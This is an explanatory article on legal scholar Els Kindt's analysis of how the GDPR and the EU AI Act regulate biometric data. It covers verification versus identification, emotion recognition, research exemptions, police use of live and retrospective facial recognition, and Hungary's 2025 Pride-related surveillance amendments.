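# Els Kindt on the biometric rules of the EU AI Act

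## Els Kindt's work and her criticism of biometric law before the AI Act

Els Kindt is a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium and Leiden University in the Netherlands. She studies the law on biometric data, which is data about faces, fingerprints, voices and other bodily or behavioural features that allow a machine to recognise a person. In 2024 the European Union adopted a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and several of its strictest rules concern biometric systems. Kindt has co-written a legal commentary on the Act's prohibitions and studied some of them for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Before the Act, she had long criticised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that still applies alongside it.

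### Career and publications

Kindt spent about 15 years in information technology law at the firm Linklaters in Brussels before she turned to research, according to the biography in van der Veen and Kindt (2019), *Biometrics challenges in the age of GDPR*. She wrote her doctorate at KU Leuven on the data protection aspects of biometric technologies. She co-edited *The privacy legal framework for biometrics* (2009), a report for FIDIS, a research network on digital identity. The report concluded that the law of the time "does not seem apt to cope" with all the problems biometrics raised. Springer published her main book, *Privacy and Data Protection Issues of Biometric Applications*, in 2013.

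Kindt has worked at KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law since July 2014 (researchportal.be, *Els Kindt*) and has been a visiting associate professor at Leiden since September 2016 (Leiden University, *Els Kindt*). At Leuven she founded the Biometric Law Lab. Catherine Jasserand, a lawyer, worked on facial recognition in public spaces as a postdoctoral researcher at the lab (Institute for Information Law (IViR), Amsterdam, *C.A. Jasserand*). In 2024 Kindt and Jasserand published an 88-page commentary on Article 5 of the AI Act, which contains the Act's prohibitions.

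Kindt also joined the board of the European Association for Biometrics in September 2018, which supports governments, civil society groups and the biometrics industry. She therefore criticizes the law without opposing the technology itself, and some of her criticism concerns rules that make the safer uses harder to plan for.

The Commission commissioned work from both scholars on how to interpret Article 5, and it divided the article between them. Kindt's study, dated 24 January 2025, covered these parts:

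- social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c)
- predictive policing, in Article 5(1)(d)
- emotion recognition, in Article 5(1)(f)
- biometric categorisation, in Article 5(1)(g)
- the procedural rules in Article 5(3) to 5(8) for exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification

Jasserand's parallel study covered the ban on live identification and its three exceptions in Article 5(1)(h), the requirements in Article 5(2), and the ban on untargeted scraping of facial images in Article 5(1)(e). Kindt (2025) describes this division of topics in *EU biometric data regulation* and says her own study is still to be published by the EU's publications office. Searches in December 2026 found no published text. The Commission issued its Guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, eleven days after the date on Kindt's study, but this timing is not evidence that her study shaped them. The German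 regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, describes the Guidelines as non-binding.

### Identification and verification

Much of Kindt's argument rests on the difference between biometric verification and biometric identification. Verification compares a person with one record to check a claimed identity. For example, before opening a payment app, a phone may compare the face in front of its camera with a template of the owner's face, a compact numerical description stored on the phone. Identification compares a person with many records to find out who the person is. A football club does this if it films everyone at the stadium gate and searches for each face in a list of banned supporters.

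The supporter at the gate has claimed no identity and may not know that a comparison took place. The risk of a false match also grows with the length of the list. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, the risk is 0.001% for someone compared with a single record and nearly 10% for someone compared with 10,000 records, assuming the comparisons are independent.

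In her 2020 chapter *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union*, Kindt adds that identification requires a database and therefore involves large-scale collection and surveillance. Verification does not need a database, because the template can stay on a device that the person controls. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and several national data protection authorities had also concluded that identification is riskier than verification.

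### The GDPR's definition and prohibition

The GDPR and its companion for police and criminal justice authorities, the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680), were the first EU data protection laws to define biometric data. Both define them as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. "Allow" refers to identification and "confirm" to verification. The AI Act has a wider definition, which omits the condition about unique identification.

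Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, with ten exceptions. A bank may use a customer's fingerprint if the customer explicitly consents. Other exceptions cover data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Member states may add their own conditions. Dutch law, for instance, permits biometric processing where authentication or security requires it. The Dutch authority still fined an organisation €725,000 in December 2019 for taking employees' fingerprints for access control.

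The Law Enforcement Directive contains no such prohibition. Police may process biometric data to identify people only if this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, and if either a law authorises it, someone's vital interests are at stake, or the person concerned has manifestly made the data public.

### The argument of 2020

Kindt first objects to the words "specific technical processing", which the Council, representing the member states' governments, added to the Commission's 2012 proposal in December 2014. As she reads the final text, these words exclude "raw" data, so a facial image in a government database, a voice recording or CCTV footage does not count as biometric data until someone uses software to extract identifying features from it. By contrast, the international technical standard on biometric vocabulary also treats the raw sample as biometric data. So does the EU's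 own regulation on the Entry/Exit System, a border database, which defines biometric data as fingerprint data and facial image.

Raw images are still personal data, so whoever stores them needs a legal basis and must follow the GDPR's general principles. Large-scale monitoring of a public place also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks, necessity and proportionality. But whoever stores raw images does not have to meet Article 9's additional requirement of explicit consent or another specific exception. Police likewise may collect facial images without meeting the Directive's special conditions for biometric data.

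Kindt thinks this protects people too late. The definition depends on what someone does with the data, but she thinks the danger begins when an organisation builds the collection. A store of clear, labelled face images is most of what a recognition system needs. Police may later search it with less transparency and without notifying the people in it, because the GDPR lets member states restrict the right to information for reasons such as public security. Her example is the collection of Clearview AI, an American company that gathered face images from the internet and licensed its recognition tool to police forces.

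Kindt reports that data protection authorities in the Netherlands, France, Greece and Italy have since fined Clearview, so they could apply the existing law to the company. But Clearview was running facial recognition on its images, which is technical processing under any interpretation. The fines therefore don't show how an authority would treat an organisation that only stores pictures.

Scholars dispute whether the definition excludes mere storage. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a set of guidelines from a European project on data protection in research, cites Kindt's 2018 article "Having yes, using no?" on this debate. Two texts that Kindt co-wrote are more cautious than her 2020 chapter. *Mapping the EU biometric data landscape*, a paper by Sumer, Menendez, Kindt and other members of the Biometric Law Lab, finds the GDPR's definition ambiguous and says that it causes diverging interpretations.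 A chapter by Sumer, Kindt and four others (2024) also calls the existing definition ambiguous. A court could read an ambiguous definition to include stored images, a possibility the 2020 chapter hardly considers.

Kindt next points out that the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, has repeatedly held that storing people's unique characteristics in databases interferes with their right to respect for private life. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the court took facial recognition and facial mapping into account and found that keeping the applicant's DNA profile, fingerprints and police photograph interfered with his private life. Under this case law, protection starts when the data are collected and retained.

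The contrast is real, but it does not prove that the EU definition is unlawful. An interference is not a violation if the state can justify it, and the Strasbourg court was not interpreting the GDPR. *Gaughran* does support the narrower claim that a state must justify keeping face images even if it never runs recognition software on them. The EU definition gives the state no special reason to seek that justification.

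The chapter then discusses whether the prohibition covers verification. This is uncertain because the GDPR's definition of biometric data mentions both allowing and confirming identification, but Article 9 refers only to "uniquely identifying". In Kindt's view, this uncertainty harms companies that want to invest in verification, or in protected templates that a user can revoke and that nobody can link across services, because they cannot tell which rules apply. She wants the law to treat identification and verification according to their risks, banning or deterring dangerous uses and perhaps encouraging those that protect privacy.

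Live facial recognition, which scans faces in a crowd as people pass, illustrates Kindt's complaint about the exceptions. The GDPR permits biometric processing for "substantial public interest" on the basis of law, but does not settle how specific that law must be about the technology. In May 2019 the Danish data protection authority permitted automatic facial recognition at the entrances to Brøndby football stadium. Citing this case, Kindt writes that it remains unclear whether the general exceptions can authorise public bodies or private companies to use live facial recognition. She argues that the GDPR and the Directive cannot resolve the question alone and that the EU and its member states need more specific laws. Human rights law requires any interference with rights to rest on rules precise enough for people to foresee how they apply.

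### What Kindt proposed instead

The 2020 chapter proposes a different definition of biometric data: personal data that relate, directly or indirectly, to unique or distinctive biological or behavioural characteristics, and that are "used or fit for use by automated means" to identify living people, to verify their identity or to verify some other claim about them. Because the definition includes data "fit for use", a photograph clear enough for face recognition would qualify from the day someone took it, even before anyone used it for that purpose.

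That breadth is a drawback because almost any sharp portrait is fit for automated recognition, while according to the GDPR's explanatory text, photographs should not systematically count as sensitive data. Kindt's proposal is aimed at databases more than single pictures, and she wants the restriction on storage to come before a prohibition on identification. But the chapter does not specify when a company's ordinary photo archive would become a restricted database.

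She also called for special legislation, which could include "bans or moratoria" on particular uses such as live facial recognition. She would exempt uses that are strictly necessary and proportionate for substantial public interests described in law. This wording is close to the GDPR phrase she criticises, so the proposal depends on how precisely the legislature describes those interests. She did not want live recognition assessed case by case where it affects the essence of a right such as peaceful assembly.

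In a 2022 chapter, "Biometric data processing: Is the legislator keeping up or just keeping up appearances?", Kindt argued for a double framework in which anyone assessing biometric processing should apply both the GDPR and fundamental rights. The two tests overlap but have different requirements. Data protection law requires a lawful purpose and data that are adequate, relevant and not excessive for it. The fundamental rights test, as her 2020 chapter sets it out, requires an accessible and sufficiently certain law, a legitimate aim, and necessity in a democratic society, which includes a "pressing social need" and proportionality between the interference and the aim.

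A club that scans faces at the stadium gate might satisfy much of the first test by deleting non-matching faces at once and keeping its list short. The second test would still require a law that clearly permits the scanning and a reason strong enough to justify scanning every visitor to find a few. Kindt acknowledges that confusion about how to apply both tests had already led to divergent and unpredictable outcomes.

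### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The AI Act approaches biometrics differently. It regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, with stricter rules for higher tiers of risk, which Kindt sets out in her 2025 article. Article 5 prohibits some practices. High-risk systems, under Article 6, are lawful but must meet detailed requirements, such as those for risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 50 imposes duties to inform people about certain systems, and the Act treats the remaining systems as carrying minimal or no risk. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

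Her article gives 2 August 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk obligations. This is now outdated, and it was never correct for most biometric systems. Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, for which the original date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend the prohibitions already in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

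| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions in Article 5, including the biometric ones | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the prohibitions | 2 August 2025 |
| General date of application, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new prohibitions, on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk obligations for Annex III uses, including biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
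| High-risk obligations for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Breaking a prohibition can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk model on the market before 2 December 2027, it may go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The prohibitions in Article 5 have no such grace period, so they also apply to older biometric systems.

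## Which data and activities are covered by the AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, so a biometric system can fall under both laws or only one.

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Kindt points out that this excludes software that only follows fixed rules written by people, without learning, reasoning or modelling. Few biometric products are excluded on this ground, because most now use trained models. The Act also exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and people's private use of AI. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, someone may run facial recognition at home without becoming subject to the Act, but the company that supplied the software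 still has a provider's duties.

### One term with two definitions

The AI Act's definition of biometric data, in Article 3(34), repeats the GDPR's almost word for word but omits the condition that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person.

A program might measure how far the corners of a person's mouth rise and how much the eyebrows move. A few such measurements may be too crude to tell one person from another. They are then not biometric data under the GDPR, but they are under the AI Act if they still relate to an identifiable person. Kindt explains that the legislators adopted the AI Act's new definition for systems like this, which recognise emotions or sort people into categories, often without identifying them.

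The change does not address Kindt's older complaint about stored photographs. The definition still includes the words "specific technical processing", so under the AI Act, as under the GDPR, an archive of clear, labelled portraits is not biometric data until someone runs software on it.

*AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024), a chapter Kindt co-wrote, traces the wording through the negotiations.

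| Text | Term and definition | Personal data only? | Unique identification required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "Biometric data", as in the GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| Council position, November 2022 | "Biometric data", without the identification condition | Yes | No |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "Biometric data", by reference to the GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "Biometrics-based data", a second and wider term | No | No |
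| Final Act, June 2024 | "Biometric data", in the Council's wording | Yes | No |

The Parliament wanted to keep the GDPR's meaning of "biometric data" and add a separate term for signals such as facial expressions, pulse, keystrokes and gait, whether or not they could identify anyone. Its definition of the new term began with "data", while the other definitions began with "personal data", so it could have covered measurements that nobody could trace to a person. The negotiators adopted the Council's definition instead. A table by Sumer and colleagues shows that the Council had proposed the final wording, although they present it as a new definition that departs from both the Commission's and the Parliament's.

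They consider the AI Act's wider definition of biometric data "logical and more comprehensive" for protecting fundamental rights. Facial data can be sensitive even if nobody uses them for identification, because software can derive emotions or ethnicity from them. But they warn that the definition may add confusion alongside the GDPR's, since both can apply to the same facial images. They conclude that the Act does not necessarily harmonise the law, and that the EU needs specific legislation that defines biometric data in a harmonised way.

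They are also concerned about how other EU laws treat biometric data. The regulations on the Schengen Information System, a police and border database, count photographs as biometric data but leave out behavioural characteristics. The one on police cooperation also includes DNA profiles, which the GDPR classes as genetic data. EU payment law doesn't define biometric data and refers only to "something the user is", which might include typing patterns or eye movements. Even the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive may differ in scope, although their definitions are identical. The GDPR has an explanatory passage on photographs, Recital 51, but the Directive has none, so one could argue that the Directive covers unprocessed police images.

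In a 2023 draft, Sumer and colleagues thought the AI Act "might be ideal" for clarifying the definition and that specific legislation "may be necessary". By 2024 they thought such legislation was necessary, but they did not draft a definition themselves, although Kindt had drafted one in 2020. They also concede that laws with different purposes may reasonably define the term differently, which weakens the case for a single definition. They also call for clear guidance on which meaning applies where, and this might remove much of the confusion without a new law.

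According to Recital 14, in the Act's explanatory introduction, readers should interpret the Act's notion of biometric data in the light of the GDPR's. This might bring back the identification condition. If it did, some emotion recognition systems would fall outside the Act, because the Act defines them by their use of biometric data. Sumer and colleagues call the two definitions "similar but different" but do not resolve the tension.

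The AI Act's definition of biometric data should probably be read without the GDPR's condition that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The recital linking the two definitions is, like other recitals, in principle not binding, and it also lists categorisation and emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data. The corresponding recital in the Commission's 2021 draft was stricter. It described the notion of biometric data as "in line with" the GDPR's and required a consistent interpretation. The final recital still helps to interpret the words that the two definitions share, such as "specific technical processing".

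### Why a system has to satisfy both laws

Kindt calls the AI Act a "lex specialis", or special law, that fills gaps that more general laws leave for AI systems. The GDPR applies to the personal data as "an additional layer".

Lawyers often use "lex specialis" for a rule that displaces a more general one when the two conflict. FPF argues that the Act is not one, because under Article 2(7) it "shall not affect" the GDPR. Its disagreement with Kindt is mostly about the label, since she does not argue that the Act displaces the GDPR. She does give the example that Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR apply to biometric data when the AI Act does not, which could mislead readers because those articles also apply when the Act does. Recital 38 of the Act uses the term "lex specialis", but to describe how the rules on live identification by police relate to the Law Enforcement Directive.

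Something that one law permits may still be unlawful under the other, because the two laws apply separate tests. The AI Act's prohibitions and high-risk rules govern the sale, supply and use of a system. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6, and for special categories also an exception from Article 9. A facial recognition system may therefore meet every requirement of the AI Act while the company using it has no legal basis for processing the faces. The Commission Guidelines use this example to show that a system permitted by Article 5 of the AI Act can still be unlawful. Conversely, even if an employee's explicit consent were valid under the GDPR, it would not lift the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

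FPF asks which law prevails if a practice banned by the AI Act involves a fully automated decision that meets an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. The two laws probably do not conflict here, because the exceptions lift a restriction in the GDPR but do not give anyone a right to use a system that another law bans.

### The dispute over verification

The hardest question under the GDPR is still whether Article 9 covers verification, such as logging in to a bank account with one's face.

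In her 2018 article, Kindt read "uniquely identifying" in Article 9(1) of the GDPR as referring to identification alone, so that the provision would not prohibit verification. Christopher Kuner and others take the same view in a 2021 commentary. Jasserand had argued in 2016 that "allow" and "confirm" in the GDPR's definition of biometric data both describe biometric recognition in general, and that the data are therefore sensitive whether they are used for identification or verification. In their 2024 chapter, Kindt and Jasserand report both positions without choosing between them, but warn that excluding verification might put fundamental rights at risk.

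Recital 51 of the GDPR refers to "unique identification or authentication", which can support either reading. Supporters of Kindt's reading can argue that the drafters treated authentication as separate and then left it out of Article 9. Opponents can reply that the drafters would hardly have mentioned authentication in a passage on special categories unless they meant to cover it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has since adopted the broader reading in its April 2023 guidelines on facial recognition by police, which treat both identification and verification as processing of sensitive data. The Spanish authority took the same position that year. AVPA, a trade association for age verification companies, applies this reading to an app that stores a facial template at registration and checks the user's face against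 it at each transaction. It says the company needs an exception under Article 9(2) and, if it relies on consent, must offer an alternative without biometrics so that users are free to refuse.

The EDPB's guidelines are not binding, and a court could prefer Kindt's reading. But a company that relies on her reading risks enforcement by an authority that follows the EDPB. Kindt has become more cautious. In 2020 she called the point uncertain, and in 2025 she wrote only that the GDPR remains the main text for verification systems, which the AI Act leaves off its high-risk list.

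The EU may settle the question by legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It includes a new exception to Article 9 for biometric verification if the mechanism remains under the person's sole control. A template stored on the user's own phone would most likely qualify. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, welcomed the exception, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. But the French government warned that any organisation could introduce biometric procedures merely because the technology was available, as Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reported in April.

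Article 9 has not changed so far. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would allow the use of sensitive data for biometric verification with new safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations cannot start until the Parliament has a position too. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition appealed to lawmakers in November not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. By early December the Parliament's talks had paused over divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party, as the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus*.

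The proposed exception for verification fits the EDPB's reading of Article 9(1) better than Kindt's from 2018, because verification would need no exception if the article did not cover it. However, legislators sometimes add an exception only to remove doubt. In substance, the proposal resembles Kindt's 2020 request that the law treat verification according to its lower risk.

In another part of the package, the Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. The AI Act uses the same definition, so the change would have reduced what counts as biometric data under both laws. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, and the Council's position keeps the existing definition.

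### An example: reading customers' emotions

Lawne notes in *Biometrics in the EU* that some businesses analyse facial expressions to gauge how customers feel. For example, a shop could place a camera above a display and use software that estimates whether each passing customer looks pleased or annoyed, then deletes the image. Nobody tries to find out who the customers are.

The shop's software is an AI system under the AI Act because it uses a trained model to infer customers' emotions. The image of a recognisable customer is personal data even if the shop keeps it only briefly, and the measurements the software takes from it are biometric data even though the shop identifies nobody. Because the software infers emotions from biometric data, it is an emotion recognition system. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so it does not protect customers, but it could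 apply if the same software also assessed the sales staff. When used on customers, the system is high-risk. The obligations for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, but the shop must already inform people that the system is operating.

Under the GDPR, the shop needs a legal basis from Article 6 and must tell customers what it does with their data. It probably does not need an exception under Article 9, because it isn't trying to identify anyone and crude measurements may not meet the GDPR's definition of biometric data.

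That would change if the software also recognised returning customers, since the shop would then be processing biometric data to identify people. It could also change if the software inferred depression or ethnic origin, because data revealing health or ethnicity are special categories however biometric data are defined. On this point, Sumer and colleagues cite an August 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about inferring sensitive information from ordinary data.

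So the same measurements can be biometric data under one law and not under the other, which can cause the confusion the 2024 chapter predicted. A shop owner might wrongly conclude from the AI Act's definition that every customer must give explicit consent, or from the GDPR's that the AI Act's biometric rules don't apply. The duties under the two laws don't contradict each other, so the shop can comply with both. The weaker protection under the GDPR seems the more serious problem. The shop might rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6, instead of consent, to use a system that the EU classes as high-risk. A data protection authority could still find that the customers' interests outweigh the shop's.

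### Research and development

Kindt's 2025 article, written for a newsletter read by biometrics researchers, explains two exemptions in the AI Act that matter to them. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

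A university group that builds an emotion recognition model only to study how faces express fear can rely on Article 2(6). The company developing the shop's software cannot, because it intends to sell a product. It can rely on Article 2(8) until it sells the product, but that exemption does not cover testing a prototype on real customers. Kindt at one point summarises the scientific exemption as excluding any system that is put into service. This is stricter than Article 2(6), which still exempts a system put into service for the sole purpose of research.

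Kindt advises product developers to prepare for the Act's obligations during development, for example by planning for any technical documentation and records that deployers will later need. She acknowledges in a note that, strictly speaking, the obligations do not yet apply at that stage. She adds that the employer, not the individual researcher, will generally be liable unless national law or a contract provides otherwise, as in cases of fraud or serious fault.

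FPF finds the boundary less clear for companies that build tools for their own use, because the Guidelines include "in-house development" in putting a system into service, while Article 2(8) of the Act exempts development before that point. FPF also describes regulatory sandboxes, where authorities guide and supervise developers, as the only place for real-world testing, but Article 60 allows providers to test some high-risk systems outside them under certain conditions.

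The GDPR applies even where these exemptions do. Kindt writes that, in principle, biometric data are personal data and researchers cannot anonymise them. Scientists who work with special categories of personal data can use the research exception in Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR if they minimise the data and apply technical and organisational safeguards. She thinks this exception should also be relevant to research that leads to AI systems, and she takes scientific research to include commercial research.

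Her summary omits that Article 9(2)(j) also requires a basis in EU or national law, which must be proportionate and protect people's rights. A research team therefore has to check its own country's legislation, and partners in another member state may face different rules for the same dataset. Cuatrecasas reports that the EDPB and EDPS also welcomed the common definition of "scientific research" that the Digital Omnibus proposed adding to the GDPR. Until lawmakers adopt one, a company that wants to use the exception for product development has to argue that its work counts as research.

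## Police use of live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, its most important ban for police forces, forbids them to use live facial recognition in public places except in three situations. In her 2025 article, Kindt explains that these exceptions apply only after a member state chooses them and passes a law. Police in a country without such a law may not use live facial recognition in public places at all.

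### What the ban covers

A use falls under the ban only if it meets four conditions:

- It is remote biometric identification, so the system compares people with a reference database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count.
- It happens in real time, meaning that the system captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays, so police cannot escape the ban by making the software wait a minute.
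- It takes place in a publicly accessible space. This means any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if it is privately owned or requires a ticket. Railway stations and stadiums qualify, but border crossings do not.
- It serves law enforcement, which covers work by police or on their behalf to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, carry out criminal penalties or protect public security.

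A shop that looks for known thieves on its own behalf does not meet the last condition. Such uses are not banned, although Kindt notes that they are in principle high-risk.

This ban covers only the use of live recognition systems. A company may still sell one to the police, as the Bundesnetzagentur confirms. The other three biometric prohibitions that Kindt discusses also cover selling a system or putting it into service. One practical reason for the difference may be that the same equipment can often search both live images and old recordings, so a ban on sales would also have blocked the sale of equipment for searches that the Act permits.

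### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification, where strictly necessary, for one of these purposes:

1. to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack
3. to locate or identify someone suspected of a serious crime, for an investigation, a prosecution or the execution of a penalty

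For the third purpose, the crime must appear in Annex II of the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the member state concerned. The threshold refers to the longest sentence the law allows, whatever sentence the suspect is likely to receive. Annex II has 16 entries:

- terrorism
- murder and grievous bodily injury
- rape
- kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking
- human trafficking
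- sexual exploitation of children and child pornography
- illegal trade in human organs or tissue
- drug trafficking
- trafficking in weapons, munitions or explosives
- trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials
- hijacking of aircraft or ships
- organised or armed robbery
- sabotage
- environmental crime
- crimes that the International Criminal Court can try
- taking part in a criminal organisation involved in any of these offences

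National law defines these offences, so the exception can be wider in one country than in another. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas criticise this in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They note, for example, that Italy, unlike Germany and Spain, had not written the international crimes into its criminal law. The difference in practice may be smaller than they suggest, because a killing that amounts to a war crime would usually also be murder, which is on the list.

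### From national law to annual report

Article 5(5) lets member states authorise live identification fully, partly or not at all. States that want exceptions must, in Kindt's words, "democratically decide" to provide them. Their law must state the legitimate aim within the Act's three exceptions, require prior authorisation for each use and notification to the authorities, and contain specific and sufficient safeguards for assessing strict necessity and proportionality. Kindt complained in 2020 that the GDPR left open how specific a law permitting biometric processing had to be. The AI Act now sets this out in fairly detailed terms for live identification by police.

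Once a state has such a law, the police must take several steps:

1. They complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes the planned use, the people it will affect, the risks to them and the measures to reduce those risks.
2. They register the system in an EU database. Police entries go into a part that the public cannot see.
3. They ask a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise the particular use. In an urgent case they may start first, but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
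4. They notify each use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and to the data protection authority.

These two authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes aggregated figures.

FPF wrote in April 2026 that completing the first step, the fundamental rights impact assessment, would depend on a template the Commission had not yet published. The assessment is harder without the template but probably still possible, because Article 27 already lists what the assessment must contain.

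Some criticism of the procedure goes too far. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a digital rights network, writes in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that police can skip both the prior impact assessment and registration in urgent cases, but Article 5(2) only lets them postpone registration. Giannini and Tas object that the Act does not specify who must weigh the seriousness of the harm against the effect on people's rights. But Article 5(3) requires the authorising court or authority to take these factors into account, so at least one body outside the police has to weigh them.

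Searches in December 2026 found no confirmed case of a member state passing a law to allow the exceptions, and no list of states that have done so, though the searches may have missed a recent law. States must notify the Commission of such laws, so the Commission should know how many states have passed them.

### An example: an abducted child at a railway station

Suppose someone abducts an eight-year-old girl, and a witness tells the police that she is on a train to the capital. The police want to connect the cameras at the main station to recognition software and search for her face.

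The police must first check that their country has adopted the exception for abducted children, because without it no judge can authorise the search. They should have completed the impact assessment and registered the system long before that day. They then ask a judge to authorise a search for this one girl, at this station, for perhaps six hours. If the train arrives in 20 minutes, they can start at once and send the request afterwards.

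The database for the search should contain only the girl's face. The police cannot add pickpockets they would also like to catch, because Article 5(2) permits the system only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual. Kidnapping is in Annex II, so the judge could authorise adding the suspected abductor under the third exception, but only if the national law includes that exception and that offence. The second exception might also allow this if the girl's life were in imminent danger.

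The software still scans everyone who walks past. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000 comparisons, scanning 50,000 travellers for one girl has about a 39% chance of producing at least one false alert. Police therefore may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based on the match alone. According to FPF, two trained people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The search must end once officers have found the girl, because it is no longer necessary.

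If she had simply gone missing and national law treated such searches as an administrative matter, the ban would not apply, according to the Commission Guidelines, because the search would not serve law enforcement. The GDPR would apply instead.

### Retrospective searches

The Act does not ban police from searching recordings after the event. It classes these "post" identification systems as high-risk, and Article 26(10) adds rules for their use in criminal investigations.

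| | Live identification | Retrospective identification |
|---|---|---|
| National law under the AI Act | Required first | Not required, but states may adopt stricter rules |
| Offences for which police may search for a suspect | Annex II offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | Before use, or requested within 24 hours in urgent cases | Requested before use or within 48 hours, even without urgency |
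| Exception from authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect |
| Information for authorities | Notification of each use | Records on request, and annual reports |
| Rules apply from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

If a camera records a burglar, for example, police may compare the face with a database without asking a judge, because they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time. They need authorisation if they then search other recordings to find out where the suspect went. Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person.

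Article 26(10) of the AI Act does not require a state to update its law before police can run retrospective searches, although EDRi argues that such searches are in effect banned until it does. The Law Enforcement Directive still limits when police may process biometric data. Police forces that already have a system may have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Giannini and Tas doubt that retrospective searches are less dangerous than live ones. Police can search more material and take more time over it, and someone may stay away from a demonstration for fear of being identified months later. This is a strong objection to treating the two differently. Live recognition lets police stop people on the spot, but both could deter people from protesting to much the same degree.

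### The dispute over Hungary's law

The boundary between live and retrospective facial recognition matters because the rules for live use are much stricter. Kindt writes that the Act defines both concepts but that they "may still evoke discussions". In an endnote to this remark, she cites Hungary's March 2025 amendments, which she describes as increasing biometric surveillance at Pride events. She does not say whether they breach the AI Act, although one of the texts she cites argues that they do.

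The Hungarian parliament passed the amendments on 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without public debate. They prohibited assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality and made taking part an infraction, a minor offence. Euronews (2025) reported a fine of 200,000 forints, about €500. Police could previously use facial recognition only for infractions punishable by detention, but the amendments allowed it for all infractions, including jaywalking.

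*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by EDRi and its partners, describes how Hungarian police match faces. Police send a still image through a direct connection to the national forensic institute's system, which compares it with templates made from photographs in government databases, including those for identity cards, passports and driving licences. The system returns codes for the five closest matches, and police decide which one may be the suspect. The institute's standard procedure instead requires two experts to confirm a match independently.

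The analysis concludes that this counts as real-time identification because police could photograph a marcher and receive a name while the march is still going on. The Commission Guidelines support this argument because they treat a delay as significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where the system captured the data. But the analysis relies partly on assumptions about how police would work, which its authors had tried to confirm through a freedom of information request.

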